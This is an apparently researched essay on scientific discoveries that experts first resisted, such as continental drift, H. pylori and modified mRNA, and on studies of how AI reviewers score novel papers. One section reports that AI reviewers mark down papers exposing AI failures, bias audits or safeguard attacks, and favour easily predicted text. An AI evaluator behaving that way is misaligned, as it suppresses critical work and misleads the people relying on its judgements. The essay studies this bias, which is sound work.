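Most geologists accepted continental drift only after geophysicists produced new evidence. In the 1950s, British researchers studying the magnetism of old rocks found that either the continents or the magnetic poles had moved, and comparisons between India and Australia pointed to the continents. The sea floor offered a sharper test. If new floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, and the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, the floor should carry parallel stripes of opposite magnetism. Lawrence Morley in Canada had this idea independently of Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain. Two journals rejected Morley's paper in 1963, including *Nature*, which published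 Vine and Matthews's version that September. Sea-floor data had confirmed the prediction by 1966, and within a few years continental drift was part of plate tectonics, the unifying theory of the earth sciences.

### Polanyi's theory of adsorption

Michael Polanyi, who later became a philosopher, was a young Hungarian army officer when he worked out a theory of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules stick to a solid. He published it in 1914 and developed it during the war. In his theory, the solid attracts gas over some distance, so the gas forms a thick layer that is densest near the surface. The American chemist Irving Langmuir soon published a rival theory, in which the layer is one molecule thick. Polanyi did not know of Langmuir's theory while he was working out his own.

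Polanyi defended his theory of adsorption in Berlin before Albert Einstein, the chemist Fritz Haber and others, but failed to persuade them. Physicists had come to believe that the forces between molecules were electrical, which meant the first layer of gas should shield later molecules from the solid. A thick layer could not then form, as his theory required. The critics were not hostile to Polanyi, and Einstein had earlier recommended his first scientific paper for publication. Their argument was based on the best physics of the day, but it was wrong. In 1930 the physicist Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to show that the attraction between molecules is not shielded in this way. Chemists were still slow to accept Polanyi's theory. They now use both theories, for different kinds of adsorption.

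Polanyi came to defend the scientists who had rejected his work. In *The Potential Theory of Adsorption*, Polanyi (1963) wrote that the authority of current scientific opinion is "indispensable to the discipline of scientific ...", although "its dangers are an unceasing menace to scientific progress". He argued that scientists have to presume that evidence against the accepted view is mistaken, even when they can't say why, because otherwise they would have no shared picture of the world to work from and cranks would take up everyone's time. Mars Hill Audio summarises his conclusion as saying that science has to run the risk of wrongly rejecting sound work.

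This is a good argument for having an orthodoxy, but it doesn't show how strict it should be. Polanyi could forgive the rejection of his theory because he had made his name with work on other subjects. A scientist with only one idea might not have stayed in science. Polanyi also admitted that he would never have developed the theory if he had known more physics, so a better grounding in the orthodoxy he defended would have prevented his own work.

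### McClintock's transposable elements

Barbara McClintock, a maize geneticist at Cold Spring Harbor, discovered in 1948 that certain genetic elements could move from one place on a chromosome to another. She published the discovery in 1950 and spoke about it at a symposium in 1951. In the best-known version, from Evelyn Fox Keller's biography, the audience responded with "stony silence", and biologists ignored McClintock until they rediscovered movable elements in the 1970s. McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983.

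Most of this account is wrong, according to *The Real Point is Control* (Comfort, 1999), which draws on archives, interviews and published papers. Geneticists working on maize and on bacteria accepted at once that the elements moved, and by the late 1950s they regarded this as a classic discovery. Two researchers at the University of Wisconsin had confirmed the movement before McClintock spoke at the 1951 symposium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Controlling Elements*.

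McClintock's colleagues instead doubted her theory that the movable elements controlled other genes, and that this control explained how an organism grows many kinds of cell from one set of genes. Comfort describes the theory as highly speculative. Geneticists discarded it after François Jacob and Jacques Monod published their own model of gene control, based on bacteria, around 1960.

In 1961, McClintock published a paper on the parallels between Jacob and Monod's system and her own. Jacob and Monod dismissed the parallels, and there is some dispute about whether they were right to. *Controlling systems and controlling legacies* (Wu, 2024) argues that they did so because they did not understand maize genetics, and that McClintock's sex also counted against her. Comfort considers the episode a poor example of sex discrimination.

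The legend has some truth. The National Academy of Sciences' *Barbara McClintock* (2024) points out that biologists took decades to see how general and important McClintock's discovery was. Arizona State University's *The Origin and Behavior of Mutable Loci in Maize* reports that other papers cited her 1950 article 136 times up to 1983 and 612 times between 2000 and 2013, a rise from about 4 citations a year to about 44. But 4 a year is hardly neglect for a mid-century paper on maize. McClintock was also partly responsible for the slow start. In January 1950 she told a colleague that she had "not dared publish" the story until the evidence was conclusive.

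### The ulcer bacterium

Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach sample in 1979. Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, joined him in 1981. In 1982 they examined 100 patients and found the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 who had a duodenal ulcer. Marshall concluded that the bacterium probably caused ulcers. Most specialists believed ulcers came from excess stomach acid and that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria.

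In 1983 Marshall submitted his findings to the annual meeting of Australia's gastroenterologists. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) reports that the society accepted 59 of the 67 submissions, but not his. The full paper went to *The Lancet* in January 1984 and got negative reviews. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005) reports that the journal's editor, Ian Munro, wrote to Marshall that he wanted to publish it and was looking for reviewers who agreed with him. The journal published the paper that June. Marshall then swallowed a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis (an inflamed stomach), though not an ulcer.

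Within months, microbiologists took up Marshall's idea that bacteria cause ulcers, although in the popular version doctors refused for years to look at the evidence. After Marshall spoke at a workshop in Brussels in 1983, several microbiologists looked for the bacteria in their own patients and found them. Thagard (1997) shows in *Ulcers and Bacteria II* that researchers had published well over a hundred papers on the subject by 1989.

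Gastroenterologists took longer, but the evidence was slow to arrive too. Thagard calls the mid-1980s case that the bacteria caused ulcers "meager". It rested on a correlation, which could also have arisen because ulcers made it easier for the bacteria to settle. The acid theory also had support. Drugs that suppressed acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, against about 30% for a placebo, according to Science-Based Medicine, a website run by doctors. The theory's weak point was that the ulcers usually returned when patients stopped taking the drugs.

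Clinical trials settled the question. In a trial Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who no longer did. Critics objected that bismuth, one of the drugs used, might be healing the ulcers by some means other than killing the bacteria. In 1993 an Austrian team tested antibiotics without bismuth. Ulcers returned in 2% of patients who received antibiotics and an acid suppressant, compared with 85% of those who received only the acid suppressant. A panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in February 1994, eleven years after the abstract was rejected but less than six after the first large trial. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

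### Modified mRNA

Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries a cell's instructions for making a protein. Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought doctors could use it to make a patient's body produce its own medicine. She had trouble winning grants, and in 1995 the university demoted her because her work on mRNA seemed unproductive, according to Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel*. She later began working with Drew Weissman, an immunologist, but most of their joint grant applications failed too. In a news report reposted by Slashdot, Weissman recalls the reviewers' reasoning as "mRNA will not be a good therapeutic, so don't bother."

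This view was defensible at the time, because synthetic mRNA provoked an inflammatory reaction that made it a poor candidate for a drug. *Suppression of RNA recognition by toll-like receptors* (Karikó, Buckstein and colleagues, 2005) showed how to solve this problem by chemically altering some of the RNA's building blocks, so the paper's reception is harder to excuse than the earlier refusals. *Nature* rejected it within 24 hours as an "incremental" contribution, according to Mind Matters (2025). When a colleague asked why the work wasn't appearing in the leading journals, Weissman replied that "no one believed the data", according to Times Higher Education's *How academia shunned the science behind the Covid vaccine*. These complaints are nearly opposite, since a result that nobody believes is unlikely to be a small step.

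The journal *Immunity* published the paper in 2005, and it attracted little attention at first. In 2010, Karikó asked for her faculty position back. Administrators refused and told her she was "not of faculty quality", according to The Daily Pennsylvanian, though she won on appeal. She left for the German company BioNTech in 2013. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines used the modification, and Karikó and Weissman won the Nobel Prize in 2023.

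The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reports that most of Karikó's colleagues published safe, incremental advances, because scientists need results to get funding but can't produce them without money. Karikó kept going for more than two decades in untenured posts, mostly because a few sympathetic colleagues had funds to spare.

### word2vec

The most recent case comes from machine learning. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, January 2013) described a way to represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words with related meanings have similar lists. The method, known as word2vec, was simpler and much faster than existing neural networks, and could learn from 1.6 billion words in less than a day.

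The bibliography DBLP lists word2vec in the workshop track of the first ICLR conference, held in 2013. CSPaper's *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution* reports that its ratings included "strong reject" and attributes its rejection to reviewers' focus on clarity, rigour and comparison with earlier work. "Rejection" slightly overstates what happened, since the conference had a middle category: of 67 submissions, it accepted 23, moved 32 to a workshop and turned away 12, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2013 Venue Overview*.

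CSPaper also makes a small error in stating that the rejected paper won a "Test of Time" award at NeurIPS in 2023. The award went to a follow-up, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, which NeurIPS had accepted in 2013. One NeurIPS reviewer called the follow-up a good paper, clear and technically correct. NeurIPS reviewers therefore recognised the method's value within the year, after reviewers at another conference had misjudged it.

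### What each training signal would have recorded

If a developer had trained an AI evaluator on the verdicts that existed around the time of each discovery, some of those verdicts would have misled it and others would have been roughly right.

| Case | Would have misled | Would have misled less |
|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | Reviews by American geologists | Early citations |
| Adsorption | The opinion of leading physicists and chemists | The decision to publish |
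| Transposable elements | Early citations, which understated its importance | The journal, and other geneticists' confirmations |
| Ulcer bacterium | Gastroenterologists' reviews, and the conference's decision | The journal, and citations within five years |
| Modified mRNA | Grant decisions, *Nature*'s decision and early attention | The journal that published it |
| word2vec | Review scores and the conference track | Citations within a few years |

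Wegener's row reflects how constantly geologists argued about drift in the 1920s. Many of them despised his theory, but a citation counts the same whether or not the citing author agrees. An evaluator trained on citations might therefore have rated the theory highly for the wrong reason. It would probably have rated the theory lower by the 1940s, when most American geologists considered the matter closed.

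No signal was reliable in all six cases, and the verdict often depended on who was judging. European geologists were more receptive to Wegener's ideas than American ones, and microbiologists were more receptive to Marshall's than gastroenterologists. A developer who trains an evaluator only on reviews from a paper's own specialty would be relying on the people who are most invested in the existing theory but also know the most about it.

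Critics also made different kinds of mistakes. They thought Wegener, Polanyi and Marshall were wrong. Scientists accepted that McClintock was right about movable elements but took a long time to see how much the finding mattered. *Nature*'s editors considered the mRNA paper too small an advance. An evaluator more tolerant of strange claims might have helped Marshall, but it would not have helped the mRNA paper.

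### Collections of rejected and forgotten papers

Juan Miguel Campanario, a Spanish physicist who studies peer review, gathered such cases more systematically. In *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (2009), he describes 24 future Nobel laureates whose prizewinning work met resistance from editors or referees, and 19 who met it from the scientific community. Hans Krebs was mainly unlucky with the timing. In 1937 *Nature* declined his letter about the cycle of reactions by which cells extract energy from food because the journal already had more letters than it could print. In the 1950s, by contrast, referees doubted the conclusion of Rosalyn Yalow and Solomon Berson, who had to remove the phrase "insulin antibody" from their title before a journal would take the paper.

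More than 500 people had won a Nobel Prize in science by 2009, so 24 is a small share. But it is a minimum, since most laureates never wrote about their rejections.

*Have Referees Rejected Some of the Most-Cited Articles of All Times?* (Campanario, 1996) examined 205 commentaries in which scientists explained how their extremely highly cited papers came about. In 22 of them (10.7%), the scientists mentioned difficulty in doing or publishing the research, though some acknowledged that the criticism had improved the paper. *Rejecting highly cited papers* (Campanario and Acedo, 2007) asked about such problems directly, in a survey of 815 scientists who had written highly cited articles. Of the 132 who replied, 85 (64%) reported problems with referees, editors or other scientists. Scientists with a grievance were probably more likely to reply, and "problems" includes difficulties much less serious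 than rejection. The true share could be almost anywhere between 10.7% and 64%.

Another approach uses citation records instead of authors' memories. "Sleeping beauties" are papers that go almost uncited for years and then are suddenly cited often. Earlier researchers had found few of them, but they used arbitrary cut-offs for how long this neglect must last and how many citations must follow. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) replaced the cut-offs with a single score and applied it to 22 million papers spanning more than a century.

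To compute the score, draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year. Then, for each year up to the best one, measure how far the paper's actual citations fall below the line:

B = sum over years of (citations on the line − actual citations) / max(1, actual citations)

Suppose a paper gets no citations for 20 years and then 20 in its best year. The line rises by one citation a year, so B is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19, or 190. If the peak of 20 came after only five years without citations, B would be 40. A paper whose citations follow the line scores 0.

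Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Scores for delayed recognition run continuously from papers with hardly any delay to a few with very long delays, and they conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Many of the extreme cases became important in a field other than the one they were published in. This fits the evidence that highly novel papers owe their late success mostly to readers in other fields.

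A paper can be little cited for decades without anyone having misjudged it. One of the highest-scoring papers, published by William Hummers and Richard Offeman in 1958, gives a recipe for making graphite oxide. Its citations rose sharply around 2007. Physicists had isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004, and the recipe was a useful step towards making it in bulk. A reviewer in 1958 who thought the paper sound but of limited interest, or an evaluator that predicted few citations, would have been right for nearly fifty years.

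### What the successes leave out

We know about all of these cases because the ideas were eventually accepted, which introduces survivorship bias. Suppose that scientists submit 1,000 papers that challenge an accepted theory, and that 10 of them are right. Careful reviewers reject half of the correct papers and 90% of the wrong ones, which is 5 correct papers and 891 wrong ones. Careless reviewers toss a coin for each paper and reject 5 correct papers and 495 wrong ones. Fifty years later, a historian would find five wrongly rejected papers in either case, and couldn't tell from them whether the reviewers had been careful or careless.

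Campanario's percentages estimate what share of successful papers met resistance, but an editor needs to know what share of the papers that meet resistance would have succeeded. In the example, the careful reviewers rejected half of the correct papers, but only about 1 in 180 of the papers they rejected was correct.

Rejected ideas that were wrong are mostly forgotten, but Science-Based Medicine describes two cases worth comparing. John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in Greece, decided in 1958 that an infection caused ulcers and began treating patients with a mixture of antibiotics. He claimed nearly perfect results in 30,000 patients. A leading American medical journal rejected his paper, the Greek authorities refused to approve his pill, and a disciplinary committee fined him. He died in 1980, shortly before Marshall and Warren's work made his idea look plausible. Nicholas Gonzalez was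 an American doctor who treated cancer with enzymes and a special diet. Like Lykoudis, he relied on selected cases and testimonials, fought with regulators and asked for a fair trial. Chabot and colleagues (2010) followed 55 patients with pancreatic cancer who had chosen either his regimen or chemotherapy. Median survival was 14 months with chemotherapy and 4.3 months with the regimen.

In 1970, a reviewer would have had little basis for backing one kind of claim over the other. Lykoudis could not identify the bacteria and had not recorded how each patient fared. Doctors have also proposed infections as the cause of many other diseases, including rheumatoid arthritis, and most of these proposals remain unproven. An evaluator that gave his theory a low probability would have reasoned well, even though the theory was largely right.

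But an unlikely theory can still be worth testing. In 1967 Lykoudis proposed a trial of 100 patients, half on his treatment and half on the standard one, and complained that officials refused even to test it. Marshall's team began a trial of the same size in 1985. For a very common disease, a trial that small would have been worth running even if the theory had only a small chance of being true. A reviewer who is asked only whether a claim is convincing will reject Lykoudis's paper and has no reason to mention that the trial would be cheap.

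Survivorship bias can also make the problem look smaller than it is. Marshall had an editor who overrode his reviewers, Karikó had colleagues who could pay for her experiments, and Wegener's idea survived his death in 1930 because geophysicists later found new evidence for it. Correct ideas without similar luck would not appear in Campanario's collections, and a neglected paper that never attracts citations would not be identified as a sleeping beauty. The cases prove that experts sometimes reject excellent work, but they are not enough to set a useful upper or lower limit on how often this happens. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a complete set of submissions, including the failures, and an independent way to find out which were right.

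## How AI evaluators have scored novel and disruptive papers

Researchers can test an AI evaluator by having it score thousands of old papers and comparing the scores with how those papers later fared. Nearly all who have done this prompted general-purpose models that had no specific training on scientific consensus. These models are weak judges of novelty and disruption. There is less evidence that they penalise unconventional work, and most of it comes from two small studies.

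### Review scores and later disruption

Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, had nine open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) review machine learning papers, mostly from ICLR and NeurIPS. They also obtained citation records for some of the papers. They calculated how the models' and human reviewers' scores correlated with several measures of each paper.

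| Correlation of review scores with | Human reviewers | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption index | −0.09 | −0.21 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Citations after five years | 0.14 | 0.21 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| "Novelty" of reference pairs | −0.10 | 0.04 to 0.10 (most models) |
| "Conventionality" of reference pairs | −0.13 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

Human reviewers tended to give disruptive papers slightly lower scores. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, showed the same tendency more strongly. If a conference accepted the 30% of papers with the best scores, and scores and disruption both followed a bell curve, it would accept about 25% of the most disruptive tenth of papers using the human scores and about 18% using the model's. These estimates are rough because real disruption scores don't follow a bell curve, but they show that a small correlation can matter a good deal for the most disruptive papers.

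The difference between the model and the humans is far from certain. Akella and colleagues don't state how many papers these correlations cover, but in a follow-up experiment on the same subset, they used 339 papers for gpt-oss-120b. If the correlations rest on those 339, each has a margin of error of about 0.11 either way, and the gap between −0.21 and −0.09 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The human figure would also be compatible with zero, which is what Huang found for ICLR review scores using a different measure of disruption. The −0.21 is the most extreme result from nine models, so it probably overstates the typical model's correlation. All nine correlations were negative, but the models scored the same papers and tend to agree with one another, so this is much weaker evidence than nine separate studies would be.

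Another possible explanation is that the model prefers papers that attract citations, and that such papers happen to be less disruptive. The standard adjustment for this is

adjusted correlation = (r_SD − r_SC × r_CD) / √((1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_CD²))

where S is the model's score, D is disruption and C is citations. From the table, r_SD is −0.21 and r_SC is 0.21. The correlation between citations and disruption in this subset, r_CD, is missing. If it were −0.3, the adjusted correlation would be −0.16. If it were +0.13, which is what Huang found at ICLR between the disruption index and citations per year, the adjusted correlation would be −0.24. So citations probably explain a minor part of the result at most.

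Other explanations are harder to rule out. Missing reference lists inflate the disruption index. If they are more common among obscure papers, a model that gives obscure papers lower scores will seem to penalize disruptive ones. The subset also overrepresents papers that became highly cited, so it provides little evidence about disruptive papers that the field ignored.

The models Akella and colleagues tested are also out of date, and newer ones score papers differently. In their main experiment, the models' average scores ran from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, far above the human ones. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026) compared twelve models with human reviewers on 898 papers. Llama-3.3-70B, which Akella and colleagues had also tested, scored ICLR papers 1.5 to 1.8 points higher than the humans did, but GPT-5.4 scored them about half a point lower. Leniency alone doesn't hurt unconventional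 papers, since adding two points to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. But newer models that differ this much in overall severity may also treat disruptive papers differently.

Better instructions can also change the scores. Akella and colleagues told two of the models that most papers deserve between 4 and 7 and that scores of 9 and 10 are for "paradigm-shifting work only". They also let the models reason for longer. The average error of gpt-oss-120b, measured against human scores, fell from 1.9 points to 1.1. Akella and colleagues report only the change in error, so it's unclear whether the new instructions raised the model's scores for papers that did shift a paradigm.

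### A possible sign error in the novelty results

Akella and colleagues take the last two rows of the table to show that the models lean slightly towards both novel and conventional combinations of references, while human reviewers lean slightly away from both. If so, the models would favour the same mixture that Uzzi and colleagues found among highly cited papers.

However, Akella and colleagues describe their two measures as Uzzi's 10th-percentile and median z scores, where a low score marks unusual pairings. They don't mention reversing the sign of the 10th-percentile score. If they used the raw scores, a positive correlation with "novelty" would mean that the models prefer papers without unusual pairings.

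The pattern in the table fits this second reading. Papers whose references are conventional on the whole also tend to have less extreme unusual pairs, so the two raw z scores should rise and fall together. The models' correlations are positive in both rows and the humans' are negative in both, as raw scores would produce. On this reading, the models slightly prefer conventional papers in both respects, while human reviewers slightly prefer unusual ones. That would support the worry about AI evaluators much better than the published interpretation. Akella and colleagues have released their dataset, so somebody could check this fairly quickly. Until then, the novelty results shouldn't count as evidence for either side, and even the largest correlation is only 0.15.

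### Rating disruption from an abstract

An ordinary review score reflects many qualities, so a model could recognise a paper as disruptive and still give it a mediocre score for weak experiments. Huang asked about disruption directly by having gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rate the "disruption potential" of every ICLR submission in his study from 0 to 10, based on its title and abstract.

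The ratings did worse than chance at picking out the 2% of papers with the most citations from other ICLR submissions, with an AUC of 0.42 compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

But a high citation count is an imperfect sign of disruption. Thousands of researchers may use a new benchmark or a reliable training trick without changing the direction of their work. Huang's prompt stated that a widely cited paper may merely consolidate existing work, that a lightly cited one may still be disruptive, and that an improved benchmark isn't disruptive. A model that followed these instructions would give low ratings to many of the most cited papers, so it is a bit unfair to score it on whether it finds them.

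The age of the papers matters too. A paper needed at least 33 citations from other ICLR submissions to reach the top 2%, and almost a third of the submissions were from 2025, so those had had practically no time to collect any. If the model rated papers on recent topics higher, this alone could push the AUC below 0.5. When Huang used citations per year instead, their correlation with the model's ratings was 0.016, indistinguishable from zero. The ratings therefore seem to be unrelated to citations, rather than consistently higher for less-cited papers.

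The ratings also barely correlated with the disruption index or the Embedding Disruptiveness Measure (EDM). This failure is more relevant because these measures are meant to capture what the prompt asked for. Human review scores at ICLR correlated no better with EDM, even though the reviewers had the whole paper and the model had only the abstract. Perhaps nobody can predict disruption well when a paper is submitted.

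The model did give high ratings to work that the community admired. It gave a 7 to most of the 27 papers that won ICLR's top award between 2021 and 2025, which put them at about the 84th percentile. EDM had placed one winner, a paper on image generation, at the 26th percentile, but the model gave it an 8, the highest rating of any winner. Memory may explain some of these ratings, because the earlier winners were already well known when OpenAI trained the model.

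Huang also had four more models rate a sample of 2,000 papers. The five models came from four companies, and the average rank correlation between any two of them was 0.60. So the models tend to agree on which papers sound disruptive, although their ratings barely track which papers later proved disruptive. On a set of 50 papers, gpt-4o-mini's ratings also matched labels from Claude Opus 4.6 reasonably well (AUC 0.75), but Claude labelled only nine of the papers disruptive in either of two runs, and the two runs agreed only weakly. If models from different companies make the same mistakes, a journal can't get an independent opinion by switching vendors. This problem matters more when many venues use these models.

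### Novelty in the text of AI reviews

Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, had eight models review nearly 700 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2021 and 2024. They sorted the strengths and weaknesses in the reviews by topic and compared them with the points that human experts had treated as decisive. All eight models, including those trained to reason at length, often praised a paper's novelty but, unlike the experts, rarely criticised a lack of it.

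An AI reviewer that credits new and derivative ideas equally could disadvantage novel work even without marking it down. Suppose a human reviewer adds a point for a new idea and subtracts one for a derivative idea, while an AI reviewer adds a point for both. The new idea loses its two-point advantage under the AI reviewer. The decision then depends more on other qualities, such as the thoroughness of the experiments. Papers that use established methods often do better on this measure because their authors can reuse standard tests.

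Findings about how some AI reviewers treat novelty may not hold for others. Shin and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024, and newer models don't all behave the same way. Li, Xiong and colleagues sorted the weaknesses raised in reviews by topic and found that the models differed from human reviewers most consistently in criticizing unclear writing less. In GPT-5.4's reviews, the share of criticism devoted to clarity was 15 percentage points lower than in human reviews. Several models instead devoted more of their criticism to papers being hard to reproduce. GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came closest to the human balance of topics overall.

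Most conference reviewers who use AI still submit the review under their own name, and may have written part of it. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical method to identify 9,775 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 that a language model had probably helped to write. These reviews mentioned originality considerably less often than an equal number of reviews from ICLR 2023. Mentions of originality changed little at NeurIPS, perhaps because nearly all NeurIPS reviews in the data were of accepted papers.

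The unassisted reviews all came from earlier years, which weakens the comparison. The same gap would appear without any effect from AI if ICLR reviewers in general had begun to write less about originality, or if the submissions had changed. It's also unclear whether the gap affected any decisions. Among the AI-assisted reviews, the correlation between how often a review mentioned originality and the score it gave was 0.01 at ICLR and 0.02 at NeurIPS.

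A randomised trial at ICML 2026 avoids the problem of comparing different years. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that the organisers randomly assigned papers and reviewers to a policy that either banned language models or allowed limited use. Allowing limited use made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer and left scores and decisions almost unchanged. This is good evidence that limited assistance doesn't change the average verdict. It's weaker evidence about unconventional papers, because they are such a small share of submissions that a fall in their scores would hardly move the average.

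Reviews written entirely by AI may differ more from human reviews. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares 9,000 such reviews from ICLR 2026 with 9,000 written by humans, all of papers about language models. The average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. But reviewers chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the two groups may have judged different papers.

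### Papers that expose failures

Some of the clearest evidence of a penalty concerns papers that mainly show that something doesn't work. In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference in which AI systems wrote and reviewed papers. Later versions of the study use models from 2026. The simulation also included 100 human-written ICLR submissions. Three AI reviewers scored each paper, a simulated author replied, the reviewers revised their scores and an AI area chair summed up. If a paper's average score was below 6, an AI system revised it in line with the reviews, and the cycle ran for up to six rounds.

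Most of the human-written papers that still had low scores at the end exposed problems with AI systems by diagnosing failures, auditing models for bias or demonstrating attacks that get around safeguards. Human reviewers had given these papers average scores between 4.5 and 6.5, and ICLR had accepted several of them.

Li, Gu and colleagues then paired each paper about failures with one that proposed a new method and had the same human score. The AI reviewers scored the papers about failures lower, by 0.48 points for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 0.31 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A gap of half a point can decide whether a paper is accepted, since many submissions score close to the threshold.

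This matters for unconventional research because a report that a popular method fails is what Kuhn would have called an anomaly. If a field's evaluators mark down such reports, researchers may take longer to notice that the paradigm has serious problems. However, bias audits and attacks on safeguards are well-established kinds of paper in machine learning, so many of them are not especially unconventional.

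The result needs replication because the sample is small and the papers first drew attention for their repeated low scores from AI reviewers. Part of the penalty found in them therefore reflects how they were identified, and a fair test would use new papers. The penalty also didn't always keep scores too low for acceptance. With Gemini as the reviewer, the papers' average score rose from 5.70 to 6.10 after four revisions, which is above the acceptance threshold, before falling back to 5.75.

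The penalty may be more for tone than for content. Among the human-written papers, abstracts with more negative words tended to get lower scores. Among the AI-written papers, which kept a positive tone throughout, scores rose with the number of negative words. Li, Gu and colleagues suspect that the penalty comes from developers' efforts to make chatbots positive and agreeable. If they're right, an author could avoid much of it by describing the same failure in more positive words.

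Other results from the simulation also suggest that wording strongly affects scores. When a language model rewrote 40% of the text of human papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The AI-written papers also scored 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than human papers on the same topics, although the AI system had predicted the experimental results instead of running the experiments. Li, Gu and colleagues showed human annotators the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead, and the annotators preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33%. These results fit the finding by Wataoka and colleagues that AI judges favour text they can easily predict. That preference could put authors with an unusual style at a disadvantage, whether or not their ideas are unusual.

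### Where AI reviews do better than human ones

In blind comparisons, however, recent AI reviews have been rated better than expert human reviews. King and Worthington used 124 drafts that academics had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays specialists to review papers before journal submission. Authors rated the human reviews very highly. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, once with the instructions given to the human reviewers and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews, and former editors of major journals judged a sample blind. The AI reviews were rated better on every criterion and contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human reviews.

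In the blog post *Is AI review better than human review?*, the bioinformatician Heng Li (2026) objects that AI models judge alike, so GPT-5.5 may have preferred Claude's reviews for reasons that a scientist wouldn't share. To guard against this, King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company, tested whether rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style changed the result, and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. Using another company's model is only a partial safeguard, because models from different companies agreed closely in Huang's study. The editors' verdicts don't have this problem, but Heng Li argues that editors who haven't read a paper as closely as its authors or reviewers can't judge the scientific depth of a review.

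Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite two. In one, covering 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, covering 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Heng Li cites a third, in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. These studies used different models, so the older results may understate what AI reviewers can do now.

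Even if correct, King and Worthington's result doesn't settle how AI evaluators treat unconventional work, because the study measures the quality of reviewers' advice, not which papers they would choose. RapidPeer asks reviewers to help authors improve a draft and tells them not to focus on whether it suits a particular journal. A reviewer who finds every mistake in two papers might still prefer the more conventional one once the authors have corrected them. King and Worthington state that they did not measure the collective consequences of switching to AI review.

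The AAAI-26 experiment shows a similar split between finding mistakes and judging importance. Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors, reviewers and committee members, and the 5,834 responses favoured the AI reviews over human ones on six of nine criteria. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews led by 0.67 points for identifying technical errors and by 0.61 for raising points that the respondent hadn't considered. Respondents thought they were more prone than human reviews to overemphasise minor issues, make technical errors and give unhelpful suggestions. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

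In 320 written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. In a separate test that supports this complaint, Biswas and colleagues inserted errors into published papers and checked whether the AI system's reviews mentioned them. The final reviews caught 76% of errors in correctness and 75% of errors in the evaluations, but only 45% of errors concerning the paper's significance. The system's significance stage had caught 53% of these, so some were lost when the system condensed its findings into a review. A single prompt to the same model caught only 26% of the significance errors.

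The AI reviews at AAAI gave no scores, which limited the harm from their weak judgement of significance. Only 14% of the reviewers and committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. Without scores, the experiment can't show whether the system would have ranked unconventional papers lower than the human reviewers did.

### Evaluators trained on community verdicts

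All of the scores above come from models that were only prompted. Apparently no one has published a test of whether an evaluator trained on scientific consensus undervalues unconventional papers, though one could easily have gone unnoticed among the many papers on automated review that came out in 2026. Tong and colleagues tested Scientific Judge, and Gong and colleagues tested their journal-tier models, for agreement with citations, review scores or journal placement. An evaluator could do well on all of these tests and still undervalue novel or disruptive papers, because such papers are too rare to affect the average much.

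The nearest thing to a direct test is *NovBench* (2026), which compares how well GPT-4o and SEA-S, a model specialised for peer review, assess a paper's novelty. Both models could identify a paper's main claim to novelty, but they tended to exaggerate its contributions and often missed some of the new ideas in papers that had several. Their positive comments stayed very close to the authors' own descriptions. Because the benchmark tests how well models describe novelty, it doesn't show whether novel papers receive lower scores.

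Results for prompted models give some indication of how trained models would behave, since GPT-5.4 with only a prompt predicted citations almost as well as Scientific Judge. But they don't transfer reliably, because prompted models already differ from one another in severity and emphasis, and consensus training rewards matching one particular signal, which could shift a model's preferences in either direction.

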